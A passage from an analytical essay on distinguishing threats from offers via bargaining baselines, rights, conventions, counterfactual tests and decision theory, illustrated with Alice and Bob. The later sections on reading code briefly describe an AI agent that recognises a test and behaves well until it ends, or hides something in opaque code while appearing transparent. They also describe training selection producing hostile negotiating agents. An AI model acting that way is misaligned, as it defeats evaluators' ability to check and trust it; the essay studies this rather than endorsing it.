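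Some published theorems come close to the general argument. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, keeps the possible agreements fixed and raises one party's disagreement payoff. Under the best-known solutions, that party gets more. Bossert names three solutions Thomson covered: Nash's; the egalitarian solution, which gives each party an equal gain over the disagreement point; and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

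When only two parties bargain and they waste nothing, whatever one gains the other loses. Thomson's result then also implies that Alice can expect to do better if she lowers Bob's disagreement payoff without lowering her own.

With three or more parties this is less certain. Thomson also found that the party whose disagreement payoff rises isn't generally the only one to gain. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, treats the effect on the other parties as a separate "other-regarding" condition. If Carol is also at the table, Alice can't assume that she will be the one to profit from Bob's weakness. In the simplest case, where all three split the gains equally in money, each dollar off Bob's disagreement payoff brings Alice and Carol about 33 cents each. Alice would get 50 cents if she were bargaining with Bob alone.

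*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) characterises the weighted egalitarian solutions partly by the condition that each player's payoff strictly falls when any other player's disagreement payoff rises. Under these solutions, however many parties there are, Alice always gains by lowering Bob's disagreement payoff, provided her own stays the same.

Treutlein notes that Nash proved his two-player game has exactly one threat point, so when both sides try to shift the disagreement point, their efforts can settle at only one outcome.

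A player might even gain from disturbing the disagreement point at random. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) proves that only one nontrivial solution is stable under small random changes to that point. Under the others, including Nash's, one player typically benefits from such changes without controlling their direction. Adopting the stable solution would remove that incentive, but the theorem doesn't cover someone like Alice, who chooses the direction of the change.

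None of these theorems proves that every baseline Bob could observe is open to manipulation, so that claim rests on an argument from four premises. The theorems concern bargainers who take the disagreement point as given. Kıbrıs points out that Nash's model treats any two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point as the same problem, however else they differ. Bob wants to turn down a deal because of how the other side arrived at it, which the model leaves out. A proof would need to specify exactly what Bob can observe and what Alice can change, and someone who specified this might find a baseline that she can't manipulate.

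## Baselines set by rights and conventions

Bob could instead set the baseline by what Alice owes him. She ought to leave his $10,000 alone, even if she has posted a bond or learned to enjoy his losses. Promising an escrow agent that she will burn his money doesn't give her permission to do it. If she has already planted the device, she ought to give him the code for free. All three proposals are threats against this moral baseline, because Bob would keep his money if Alice met her obligations, and he loses it if he refuses her.

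With a moral baseline, Bob also does not have to pick a date. The bookseller's contract affects the baseline because it gave the buyer a claim. Alice's bond gave nobody a claim, so it has no effect. Bob never had a right to Alice's spare machine, so her price for it remains an offer.

Rights also distinguish a hostile Alice from a neighbour with annoying habits. Suppose Jones strongly disapproves of how much television Smith watches, and Smith proposes to cut down for a fee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Michael Gorr accepted that his own account would count this proposal as coercive. It is an offer against a moral baseline, because Smith has a right to watch as much as he likes. Alice has no right to ruin Bob, even if she has always wanted to, so her proposal is a threat against the same baseline.

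In the four-premise argument, Alice can change what Bob observes but not what he is entitled to. Bob still has to find out the facts his rights depend on, such as who planted the device. If Alice can pass for an honest locksmith, he will get those facts wrong even though he uses the right baseline.

### The two pharmacists

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) is the fullest defence of this approach. *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) adapts a pair of cases from it. In the first, a private pharmacist sells a customer medicine he urgently needs for a reasonable $50. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist who must dispense the medicine free demands $50 for it. The customer faces the same choice both times, but only the second pharmacist seems to wrong him, and it seems he could justifiably ask for his money back only in the second case. The relevant difference is that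 in the second case he already had a right to the medicine.

One could also describe the difference without mentioning rights, by saying who pays the pharmacist's salary. Garnett grants that some such description will always exist, but argues that nobody would think the salary mattered if it didn't affect what the pharmacist owed the customer.

Under Wertheimer's theory of coercion, as Kiener explains, the proposal must be illegitimate and the target must be morally entitled to give in. Someone may be entitled to damage a car if he will otherwise lose an arm, but not to kill a person if his flowers will otherwise be trampled. Bob seems entitled to pay $1,000 to save $10,000, though that is less clear if his payment would encourage Alice to visit his neighbours. The second condition matters for excusing what a target did under pressure, but Bob needs only the first to apply his policy of refusing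 threats.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, Wertheimer allowed several baselines and held that the choice between them depends on what is at issue. A drowning swimmer who pays a passing boatman $10,000 for rescue ends up better off than he could have expected to be if left in the water, but worse off than if the boatman had rescued him for free, as the boatman should have done. Both descriptions are true and useful. But someone who has to accept or refuse a proposal needs a rule for choosing between two baselines when they lead to different conclusions.

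### Nozick's rule and Feinberg's four cases

Nozick's rule, which he used for the slave case, is to take whichever baseline the target prefers. This suits Bob well, because however far Alice lowers what he can expect, he can use what she owes him as the baseline instead.

The rule disadvantages generous people, though. If Alice had lent Bob her machine free for years and now wanted $1,000 a year for it, she would be threatening him under it, like the merchant who raises his prices. If she had foreseen that, she might never have lent him the machine. Kiener credits Daniel Lyons with the objection that Nozick gives the target's preferences too large a role, and Joel Feinberg with a criticism of the baselines themselves.

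Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, compares several tests with what he takes to be common sense. His cases are an ordinary gunman, the slave, the drowning swimmer, and a banker who will foreclose on a woman's mortgage unless she sleeps with him. She is behind on her payments, so the banker would be within his rights to foreclose.

| Test | Gunman | Swimmer | Slave | Banker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
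| Common sense | Threat | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Moral: what the proposer ought to do | Threat | Threat | Threat | Offer |
| Statistical: what usually happens | Threat | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Same circumstances, without the proposed harm | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |

The moral and statistical tests each get one case wrong. Feinberg repairs the statistical test by choosing a different generalisation. People stranded in the middle of that lake usually drown, but a boat crew that reaches a drowning swimmer and can help usually rescues him. The boatman is making a threat when judged against that expectation. The moral test can't be repaired in the same way, and Feinberg concludes that it works only where people generally do what they ought to.

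Feinberg's case against the moral test depends heavily on the example of the slave. He thinks that a man who says "do as I say or I will treat you as usual" isn't making a threat, while Nozick thinks the slave's owner plainly is. Readers who agree with Nozick will conclude that the moral test classifies this example correctly and the statistical test doesn't.

The repair still lets Alice manipulate the baseline. Money in a safe usually survives the night, but she would prefer the generalisation that money in a safe with a running incendiary device usually doesn't. She could also make the harm usual by pressing the button every January.

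This matters less to Feinberg than to Bob, because Feinberg thinks offers can be coercive too. He describes a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving surgery if her mother becomes his mistress. The millionaire didn't cause the illness, yet he leaves the mother with no acceptable alternative. Bob could extend his policy to everything Feinberg would call coercive, but he might then have to refuse rescue from people who had done nothing to endanger him.

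### Buying the right first

The banker example shows a weakness in the moral baseline that Feinberg wasn't looking for. Someone who has a right to do harm can charge for not doing it, and rights can often be bought.

Suppose Bob has paid his mortgage late for years and the bank has always tolerated it. Alice buys the loan and tells him she will foreclose unless he pays $1,000 on top of what he owes. She has the right to foreclose, so relative to the moral baseline she is offering him leniency. The statistical baseline protects him better here, because he could have expected that leniency without paying for it.

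Or suppose Bob grows $10,000 worth of vegetables with water from the village's only well, whose owner has always charged a few cents. Alice buys the well for $500 and asks Bob for $1,000 for the season's water. If owners may do as they like with their wells, this is an offer. Alice spends the same $500 that the device would have cost, makes the same profit in the first season, and still owns the well afterward.

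One could answer that nobody may own the only well on those terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a condition in Locke that would support this answer. People may take land and resources for themselves as long as there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Alice can't lower a baseline set by this condition by buying things. It is less clear that the condition covers Bob, who would lose his crop but not starve, and Alice may never have accepted it.

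She could also persuade the council to change the law so that anyone could destroy a safe left unattended for 30 days, and then sell Bob an exemption. She might also use custom, since many legal systems turn long-tolerated use into a right. If she crossed his field every day for 20 years, she could then charge him money to stop crossing it.

A defender of the moral baseline will say that bylaws and habits don't settle what people morally owe one another. This is a good reply, and Alice can't get a council to repeal a moral right. The drawback is that Bob has nowhere to look up his moral rights, whereas he and everyone who deals with him can look up the law and watch what his neighbours do. Alice can do this too, so she can find out what she has to change.

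Some moralised accounts (those that require settling a moral question before calling something coercive) try to deal with the mortgage case directly. They count a proposal as illegitimate if the act is permissible but the proposer should not make it depend on that demand. Kiener's example is a threat to report someone's crimes unless he enrols in a clinical trial. Feinberg discusses Jeffrie Murphy's version, on which "Sleep with me or you're fired" is coercive and "Come to work on time or you're fired" isn't. Those two are easy to tell apart, but lenders routinely charge for extra time, so to condemn Alice one would need to know what a fair charge for leniency is.

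### Disagreement and circularity

Bob can refuse Alice's proposals even if she disagrees with him about rights, and he can deter her from making them as long as his refusals are predictable. Even if Alice had no morality herself, she could study Bob's, work out which proposals he would turn down, and not make them.

Moral baselines cause conflict when people's claims overlap. If Bob believes that idle machines belong to whoever can use them, he will call Alice's $1,000 price a threat, refuse it and lose $9,000. Alice, meanwhile, will call his refusal to pay aggression if she believes that the valley's money is partly hers. Each can then sincerely resist what they see as the other's extortion until the conflict has destroyed everything they were arguing over. Targets can also shift a moral baseline in their own favour by coming to believe that others owe them more.

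Even people with similar values disagree about particular cases. Garnett describes a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the usual price, to a buyer who isn't responsible for his poverty. The seller has no right to the buyer's money, so a moralised account finds no coercion, but many people think there is some. Garnett argues that "coercion" covers two ideas, a wrong that one person does to another and a way someone's life goes badly when they are subject to another's will. He thinks moralised accounts are broadly right about the first and miss the second.

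A moral baseline also makes it harder to explain why Alice's proposal is wrong. If the proposal is coercive only because burning the money would violate Bob's rights, one can't then say that it is wrong because it is coercive. Anderson argues in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that people need to be able to give coercion as a reason. For example, governments stop private groups from enforcing their will on others, even when the groups have admirable aims. The natural reason is that the groups use coercion, but this would explain nothing if "coercion" already meant "wrongful pressure".

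This circularity isn't a problem in the case of Bob's savings, because he already thinks that burning them would be wrong and uses the label only to decide whether to pay. It is a problem in the case of the well, because the villagers can't use the claim that Alice's price is coercive to show that she shouldn't own the well. On this view, they have to know whether she should own it before they can call the price coercive.

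### Hale and "baseline nihilism"

Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, tried to describe coercion without relying on rights. His 1923 essay "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" starts from the fact that a factory owner can keep others out, because the police will remove anyone who ignores him. He can therefore set terms for letting people in, which narrows what everyone else can do. Hale concludes that enforcing property is coercion. Workers coerce the owner in turn when they withhold their labour, and if the state took over the factory, it would only transfer the power to coerce to different people. Hale meant "coercion" as a description and was careful to say that it condemned nobody.

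On Hale's account, Alice coerces Bob both when she threatens to press the button and when she withholds the spare machine. The account therefore doesn't help someone who wants to refuse one proposal and accept the other.

In *Are markets coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026), Zwolinski argues that Hale's reasoning is no use to critics of capitalism. The law lets people keep others from using their bodies as well as their property, so by Hale's reasoning, as Zwolinski put it when announcing the article, a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it. He traces the problem to what he calls "baseline nihilism". Every set of rules narrows some people's options compared with some other possible set, so if any of them can serve as the baseline, coercion is everywhere and its total never changes, even between Sweden and North Korea. Writers who cite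 Hale to call markets tyrannical can't accept this conclusion, but Hale could, since he mainly wanted to show that laissez-faire had no special claim to be free of coercion.

Zwolinski proposes separating the question of whether coercion has occurred from the question of how much it matters. The first question is factual. Coercion occurs when someone uses institutionally backed power to restrict another person's options, so a zoning law that closes a road is coercive, but a landslide that closes it isn't. The second question is moral, and the answer depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly the power controls the person. A company town whose only employer pays subsistence wages is bad by all three criteria. A competitive labour market with a safety net is much better, although it is still coercive because its workers can't walk into a factory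 and use the machines.

This ranks labour markets sensibly, but it doesn't distinguish between Alice's proposals. No institution backs her button, but none backs a mugger either, and Zwolinski calls mugging a paradigm of serious coercion, so he presumably means the definition to cover cases without institutional backing. In both the button case and the machine case, Bob ends up with nothing if he refuses to pay, and he has nowhere else to turn. Only the directness of Alice's power could distinguish the two cases.

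The factual question of whether Alice restricts Bob's options also depends on an unstated baseline. Once the device is running, she gives him an option he lacked a minute earlier. To say that she restricts his options, one has to compare his position with what it was before she planted the device, and explain why that is the right baseline.

### Looking at the proposer

Mitchell Berman and Scott Anderson both focus on the proposer rather than the target's position. Berman's article "The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims" (2002) keeps the moral judgement but applies it to the proposed action. As Garnett describes this type of account, a proposer wrongs the target by coercion only if she proposes to violate someone's rights in order to make the target comply.

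Berman also thinks people call things coercion for different purposes, such as blaming the proposer, excusing the target or cancelling the target's consent. Kiener illustrates the difference with a threat to break a man's window unless he kills someone. The threat wrongly interferes with the man, but it wouldn't excuse the killing. Bob has another purpose, which is to know which proposals to refuse so that people stop making them.

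Berman's question is easy to answer in the button case, with or without a bond, because burning Bob's money is wrong. In the device case, Alice proposes only to go home if Bob refuses. That is wrong only if she planted the device, so Bob still has to find out who planted it.

Anderson also drops the moral judgement. A police officer who orders a robber to drop his gun or be shot is doing much the same thing as the robber. Anderson concludes that the officer coerces the robber and is right to do so. He argues that people don't usually think threats made in defence of others are even slightly wrong, and that states have long claimed a monopoly on exactly this kind of coercion. The officer and the robber both have power over someone else. In a later article, *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), Anderson develops this into an account on which, in Kiener's summary, one person coerces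 another by using a large difference in power to constrain or alter what the other can do.

Power also helps explain why threats work even though carrying them out rarely benefits the threatener. Anderson thinks it unwise to test how rational a threatener is when she can do great damage and lose little by it. Even if Alice had posted no bond, Bob might prefer not to find out whether she would spend $500 to burn his $10,000.

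This account appeals to Bob because it treats Alice's preparations as evidence of coercion, whereas a predictive baseline takes them as given. The bond and the device count as such evidence because they are ways of acquiring power over him. Two agents could also agree on who can hurt whom, and what they would lose by doing so, without sharing any values.

However, the account may cover too much. Anderson lists control of wealth and tools among human powers, and Alice has that sort of power over Bob when she owns the only machine he can use. One could count only force and violence as coercion, as most writers did before 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alice would then not be coercing Bob over the machine or the well, but the police officer still would be, and Bob had better obey the officer. So Bob can't just refuse whatever is coercive in Anderson's sense, and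 he needs a further test to distinguish the officer from Alice.

### Settling for a convention

People who disagree about rights may still agree on what to expect. Armstrong observes in *Extortion and trade negotiations* that norms often create defaults, and that extortion is easiest to recognise when it also breaks a norm or betrays trust. He thinks having some default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is.

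Suppose one village expects owners to lend out idle machines and another expects them to charge. Bob can adapt to either custom, borrowing the machine in the first village and setting aside $1,000 to pay for it in the second. But if Bob follows the first custom and Alice, the machine's owner, follows the second, he refuses to pay, she scraps the machine, and together they are $10,500 worse off than if he had bought it.

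Conventions often form around a focal point, Schelling's term for a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to. A comment on the forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests that "do nothing" is the usual focal point, since most people have no dealings with most other people. The commenter adds that the focal point can shift. Someone who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond looks like a blackmailer, although he proposes only to do nothing if he isn't paid. When firefighters strike, the union and city hall each accuse the other of endangering the public.

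Armstrong gives a harder case, in which one person has water, another has food, and both will die if they don't trade. If the default is no trade, either can demand any terms and call it an offer. But neither wants the trade to fail, and realistically it never will, so we could instead take the default to be a trade just large enough to keep both alive. Refusing to trade that much would then be a threat.

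Defaults can also change during a negotiation. Armstrong remarks that once the American blockade of Cuba was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war, so hardly anything could count as extortion by comparison. In the pay dispute, he asks whether a provisional understanding between union and management becomes the default for the next round. A convention must therefore specify when the default is fixed. For example, "do nothing" protects Bob from the device if it applies from before Alice touched his safe, but favours Alice if it applies only from now on.

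Changing a convention at least costs more than changing one man's expectations. In a town of 1,000 savers, Alice might have to burn the money of half of them before people thought it normal. At $500 each, that would cost her $250,000. A gang or a conquering army could do it more easily. It would also cost her little where no custom exists yet, because the first few cases might set one.

Choosing a convention by asking what the parties would otherwise have agreed on would be a mistake. It would save them the trouble of bargaining, but if Bob would have ended up paying anyone who posted a bond, the convention would require him to pay.

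Agents that share no morality can still use a convention to set the baseline, as long as each expects the others to follow it. Complete strangers may not share a convention either. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using agents' boundaries instead. A boundary is whatever separates an agent from its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane. The baseline would be a situation where nobody crosses anyone else's boundary without permission.

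If Bob's savings are inside his boundary, this baseline gives the same answers as the moral baseline but requires people to agree on less. Alice crosses the boundary if she presses the button, whatever she has promised or come to enjoy. She already crossed it when she planted the device, so she can't treat the countdown as the starting point. She doesn't cross it by scrapping her own machine. The boatman who leaves a swimmer to drown doesn't cross a boundary either, so his $10,000 price would be an offer, which people who believe in a duty to rescue will dislike.

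It is hard to establish that Bob's savings are inside his boundary. A stranger could see where his skin ends, but his bank balance is an entry in someone else's records, and it is his only because the bank and the courts say so. The well was outside everyone's boundary until Alice bought it. For a software agent, the boundary may be little more than a list of access permissions, which the server's administrator can edit before the negotiation begins.

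## Tests based on why the harmful option exists

If an administrator removes some of a software agent's access permissions the day before a negotiation so that the agent will make concessions to get them back, the agent can recognise the threat from that motive alone, without a theory of rights or boundaries.

In the counterfactual test, Bob's baseline is what would have happened if Alice had not expected him to give in. He has to apply the test to her preparations as well as her final act. Once she has posted the bond, she will press the button whatever she expects of him, so he needs to ask whether she would have posted the bond without expecting him to give in.

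| What Alice did | What she would have done had she expected Bob to refuse | What Bob would have had | Her proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the bond | Kept her deposit and left the button alone | $10,000 | Threat |
| Came to value his losses at 6 cents on the dollar | Kept her old preferences and left the button alone | $10,000 | Threat |
| Bought the device | Kept her $500 | $10,000 | Threat |
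| Put a price on her spare machine | Scrapped it | $0 | Offer |

In all four cases, Bob ends up with nothing if he refuses. In the first three, he would have kept his $10,000 if Alice hadn't hoped to be paid, so her proposal is a threat.

This test also works where Alice buys a right first. If she had expected Bob to refuse her price for water, she would have left the village well with its old owner, so by this test her price is a threat even if she owns the well outright. But the test treats someone who buys a block of flats to raise the rents the same way, and most people wouldn't call every such buyer an extortionist.

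Bob also has to ask about everyone who stood to gain. Dave only bought the code to the device, and Carol has always disliked Bob. But if Alice hadn't expected to make money from Bob, Dave would have had no code to sell and Carol would have had no button to press.

Some results depend oddly on the proposer's character. In the 2010 forum discussion of blackmail, one participant considered rescuers who ask for $1,000 to save a drowning child. Someone who would otherwise have saved the child for nothing is making a threat, while a machine that cares only about paperclips is offering a trade. This distinction is useful to the child's parents, because the kinder rescuer will probably jump in even if they refuse to pay, though it seems unfair that the kinder rescuer gets the worse label.

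### Whether a reputation for refusing would help

A closely related test is based on Bob's reputation instead of Alice's expectations. Bob would like extortionists to choose someone else and traders to choose him, so the proposal is extortion if a reputation for refusing would leave him better off, and trade if a reputation for accepting would. If Alice knows that he refuses threats, she leaves the button alone and he has $10,000 instead of $9,000. But if she knows that he never buys machines, he has nothing instead of $9,000.

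The two tests usually agree, but they can disagree when Alice has more than one target. Suppose her $500 device works on a hundred safes at once. She wouldn't have bought it if she had expected everyone to refuse, so her demand is a threat by the counterfactual test. But she would have bought it even if Bob alone had a reputation for refusing, so that reputation would cost him $9,000 without stopping her.

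Criminal law gives a similar result. Legislators would have little reason to threaten prison as a deterrent if they expected nobody to respond to it, so by the counterfactual test they are threatening thieves. Yet a thief known for ignoring threats will probably go to prison anyway, because the state wants others to see that it punishes theft. A policy of never giving in to anything that counts as a threat under this test would therefore be bad for him.

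Hard bargaining causes trouble for both tests. Suppose Alice asks $9,900 for the spare machine but would take $1,000 if she had to. Bob would gain from a reputation for refusing anything above $1,000, so by the second test she is extorting him. The result of the counterfactual test depends on which prices we imagine she expected him to refuse. If she had expected him to refuse only the high price, she would have sold him the machine for $1,000, so her demand is a threat. If she had expected him to refuse every price, she would have scrapped the machine, so her demand is an offer.

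### Reasoning about something that didn't happen

Alice has already planted the device by the time Bob applies either test. Vladimir Nesov, who started the 2010 discussion, thought this was a serious problem for any appeal to a "default". Bob knows that the history in which Alice left him alone is false, but so is a history in which a stranger gives him $1,000. He needs a reason to compare her proposal with the first history rather than the second.

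Other participants answered that the first history is closer to the real one, since a small change in Alice's thinking would have produced it. Bob could also have produced it himself by convincingly committing to refuse, because Alice would then have left him alone, but no commitment of his would have produced a generous stranger.

Nesov wasn't satisfied with these answers because they describe which imaginary history people choose, but not why someone acting in the real world should care about it. The problem is harder if Alice is a program and Bob has read her code. He can then work out that this program, with these inputs, makes the demand. Supposing that it doesn't creates a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Bob needs a principled way to suppose that the program did something else without making every conclusion follow.

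Nesov suspected that "blackmail" might be the name people give to their feeling that they should refuse, which they reach by reasoning they aren't aware of, rather than a type of situation. If so, the rule "don't give in to blackmail" doesn't help Bob, because he has to decide whether to refuse before he can apply the word.

One version of the counterfactual test depends on what Alice would do if she thought Bob couldn't respond to incentives. A participant objected that this doesn't specify how Bob would behave, since he might refuse everyone, pay everyone or toss a coin. If Alice expected him to toss a coin, she would gain $1,000 half the time and lose $500 the other half, so she would still post the bond, and her proposal would count as an offer under this test.

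We can avoid this by asking what she would do if she expected him to refuse, but the answer still depends on why she expects it. She will probably leave him alone if she thinks he can't pay, but she might burn his money to impress his neighbours if she thinks he is merely stubborn.

### Choosing a policy that others predict

Logical decision theories are an attempt to reason properly about such cases. Under causal decision theory, the more familiar view, Bob should choose the act with the best effects from now on. The device is already in his safe and refusing won't remove it, so he should pay. Under a logical decision theory, he should choose the policy that does best given that others may have predicted it. If Alice bought the device because she foresaw that he would pay, a policy of refusing would probably have kept him out of this situation.

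How well refusing works depends on how well Alice predicts whether Bob will pay. Suppose she buys the device only when she thinks he will pay her $1,000, and she is right about him with probability *p*.

Average result if Bob's policy is to pay = $10,000 − $1,000 × *p*

Average result if his policy is to refuse = $10,000 × *p*

Refusing is better if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. If she is right 95% of the time, refusing leaves him with an average of $9,500 and paying leaves him with $9,050. If she is right only 80% of the time, refusing leaves him with $8,000 and paying leaves him with $9,200. A higher price lowers the threshold, to about 68% at $4,750.

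Bob can sometimes benefit from refusing without using an unusual decision theory. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a causal agent can commit in advance to policies that will later be against its interests to follow. If Bob publicly binds himself before Alice goes shopping, his commitment causes her not to buy the device. The theories disagree about what Bob should do if he has made no commitment and finds the device already running.

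Logical decision theories don't fully answer Nesov either. Their supporters acknowledge that nobody has yet specified one completely, and one of the missing parts is an account of what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different output from the one it gives.

### Stones and boulders

In 2024, Mikhail Samin argued on the same forum that agents who reason this way can discourage threats by giving in with a carefully chosen probability instead of always refusing. He advised them to do the same when the other player's behaviour seems not to depend on theirs, as with a stone that has "Threat" written on it.

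A critic raised the case of a boulder rolling towards a car. Any sensible driver would swerve, and would also swerve for an animal too simple to predict what drivers do. But if drivers swerve for anything that can't respond to them, agents gain by appearing unable to respond.

Samin replied that drivers should swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that someone made to influence drivers. If an agent turns itself into a boulder because it expects some drivers to swerve, it is making a threat, even if it never thought about the particular driver it meets. Another participant added that an agent who turns into a rock for one encounter and collects the money afterwards is still an agent. If an agent sends a rock or a messenger with no authority to bargain, the driver should think about the sender.

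In the same exchange, a critic warned that people who ignored all threats would also ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house", and suggested that a proposer isn't making a threat if carrying out the proposal leaves them no worse off than never having made it. By that test, Alice would not be making a threat once she had learned to enjoy Bob's losses. Samin agreed about the mortgage but added the condition that nobody has shaped the proposer's preferences in order to influence the target. A lender repossesses houses to recover its money, and a landlord evicts people to make room for tenants who pay, so neither is making a threat in this sense.

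Even with that addition, the rule doesn't count some coercive proposals as threats. For example, bandits might demand half a village's wheat when they could get what they want by killing the farmers. If they would have attacked anyway, their demand is not a threat under this rule, and the farmers should hand over the wheat. One participant thought this considerably weakened the advice to refuse threats.

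### When Bob can't see the history

Samin's reply applies only once Bob knows where a boulder came from, and natural and artificial boulders look alike from the road. A hostile agent can claim that it inherited its hostility, or that its designers had other purposes, and Bob may have no way to check. A participant in another discussion said that giving way to harmful agents who aren't acting strategically is safe only if one can tell them from those who are, and others know that one can.

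Bob can therefore make two mistakes. He can reward people for making boulders, or he can refuse an Alice who was always hostile and lose his money for nothing.

Alice may also have had several motives. Suppose she has long disliked Bob, and there was a 30% chance she would have pressed the button this year even with no prospect of payment. The prospect of $1,000 led her to post a bond that makes her certain to press it if he refuses. Her proposal is a threat, because refusing now leaves Bob with nothing, whereas he would otherwise have had $7,000 on average. But he still does better by paying $1,000, which leaves him with $9,000. If she demanded $4,750, paying would leave him with only $5,250, and a reputation for refusing would be worth more to him. So when motives are mixed, knowing that a proposal is a threat doesn't settle whether to refuse it.

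Selection, which kept the photographers near the hotels, is harder to handle because it needs no motive. Suppose a company trains thousands of negotiating agents and keeps the ones that bring in the most money. If targets pay hostile agents, the company may end up with hostile agents without asking for them. None of these agents expected anything when it became hostile, so asking what it expected won't identify the problem. Bob would have to ask whether agents like this one would exist if targets like him didn't pay.

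### Reading code and training records

Even if Bob could read Alice's code and all her earlier versions, he might not learn why she became hostile. Training records might show what her developer rewarded, but she could have changed for reasons that aren't in any log.

If Bob had a working copy of Alice from last week, he could run the counterfactual test directly by convincing the copy that he never pays and watching whether it still buys the device. But the copy might recognise the test and behave well until the test ended. An agent that wants Bob's trust has a reason to make itself easy to understand, and an even stronger reason to seem easy to understand while hiding something in a part of its code that he can't follow. For a trained agent, the equivalent experiment might be to repeat the training in a world where nobody pays, which would be expensive and might not give a clear answer.

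DiGiovanni discusses a similar difficulty when one AI promises another that it won't demand more just because the other has agreed to a procedure that makes conflict less damaging. The second AI has to verify what the first would have demanded if it had believed something different, after a period in which many things could have influenced it. He thinks this could be harder than verifying other commitments.

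In one of the three settings in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), players can credibly reveal how they would play a game by default and then commit to act according to what they reveal. If Alice could do that, Bob could promise to pay only people who would press the button by default. But the usefulness of this promise depends on the date of the default she reveals. If she reveals how she would play today, that default already includes her 6-cent preference.

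Imperfect records could still be useful. Suppose Bob inspects everyone who has a button, refuses those who seem to have made themselves hostile, and pays the rest $1,000. An Alice who cares only about money gains $1,000 if he pays her and loses $500 if he refuses, so he deters her if he catches more than two-thirds of people like her. Suppose also that one in twenty of the people he meets each year were always hostile, and that he wrongly refuses a tenth of those. If he deters everyone else, he loses an average of $95 a year, compared with $500 if he refused everyone.

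### A threatener can ignore policies too

Bob's refusals protect him only if Alice takes them into account, and researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk object that nothing forces her to. DiGiovanni argues that agents who demand a fair share and reject unfair ones expect others to adjust to this policy, while deliberately not adjusting to anyone else's. In the 2024 exchange, a researcher from the center applied the argument to threats, saying that targets and threateners each gain by adopting a policy that doesn't depend on the other side's, if the other side responds to it.

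In the table, Alice either threatens only people she expects to pay or threatens everyone. Bob either refuses every threat or pays when he would otherwise lose his money. Alice can see Bob's policy whenever she wants, and she always carries out a threat that fails.

| | Bob refuses every threat | Bob pays to avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens only people she expects to pay | She makes no threat, and both keep $10,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
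| Alice threatens everyone | Alice $9,500, Bob nothing | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |

Once one side's policy is fixed, the other does better by adapting to it, so each side wants its own policy to be the fixed one. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

The counterfactual test correctly labels Alice's proposal a threat even when she threatens everyone, because she adopted that policy because she expected enough people to pay. Bob can still lose his $10,000 if he recognizes the threat and refuses.

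She may also have committed herself before learning anything about him, which can be a reasonable gamble, as it was with the bond. DiGiovanni makes the general point that the best strategy given what an agent knows at the time may not turn out best.

Defenders of logical decision theories reply that the order of events needn't matter. Bob can ignore the bond and follow the policy he would have chosen before he knew about it. DiGiovanni answers that Alice can ignore his refusal in the same way. If neither lets the other's demands influence them, they are playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, in which each is more likely to drive straight the more strongly they expect the other to swerve.

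They would avoid a crash if they reasoned similarly enough that each could count on the other to make a compatible decision. DiGiovanni doubts that even very capable agents would be that similar. Two agents could accept the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on who an agent is likely to meet, so agents with different histories might learn different methods. Some may also face important negotiations before they have become very good at reasoning about them.

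One reader of his post replied that Alice might have Bob's source code and see that he won't accept, or might know from experience that most agents refuse. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important, but noted on the first that Bob has the same reason as Alice to give way if he can see that she has committed herself.

Another reply is that Alice isn't really ignoring Bob if she threatens him because it might work. She would stop if she were sure that it wouldn't, so he should refuse and let her learn that it doesn't work. This fairly describes Alice when she chose her policy, but it doesn't help Bob if she has already posted a bond that she can't cancel.

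However, the two sides may not be in equal positions. Targets could cooperate, since they all gain if everyone refuses, and "never give in to threats" might become a focal point that threateners come to expect. The researcher who raised the symmetry in 2024 accepted that cooperation could favour targets, but thought other differences could favour threateners. Bob's much larger loss from a clash is one such difference.

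DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He thinks aggressive demands are generally riskier than fair ones, because fewer counterparts will accept them. But he doesn't think anyone can be confident that every powerful AI will find the risk too great.

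## Bargaining rules that make shifting unprofitable

Alice shifts the baseline because Bob gives way more readily to offers than to threats. Bob could answer every proposal in a way that leaves her no better off for having prepared it. He then wouldn't have to tell threats from offers, or find out about her bond, her preferences or her device.

### Accepting unfair terms some of the time

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who accepts anything invites offers of $1. Refusing everything below $5 gives proposers a reason to offer $5, but it leaves the responder with nothing when a proposer honestly thinks $4 is fair.

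The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a compromise, which Mikhail Samin set out in the 2024 post that started the argument about boulders. The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer can expect slightly less than a fair share. For example, if a proposer offers $4 out of $10, hoping to keep $6, and the responder accepts just under five times in six, the proposer can expect just under $5, which is less than an even split would have brought.

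| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance that the responder accepts | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | Just under 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | Just under 71% | $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | Just under 56% | $0.56 |

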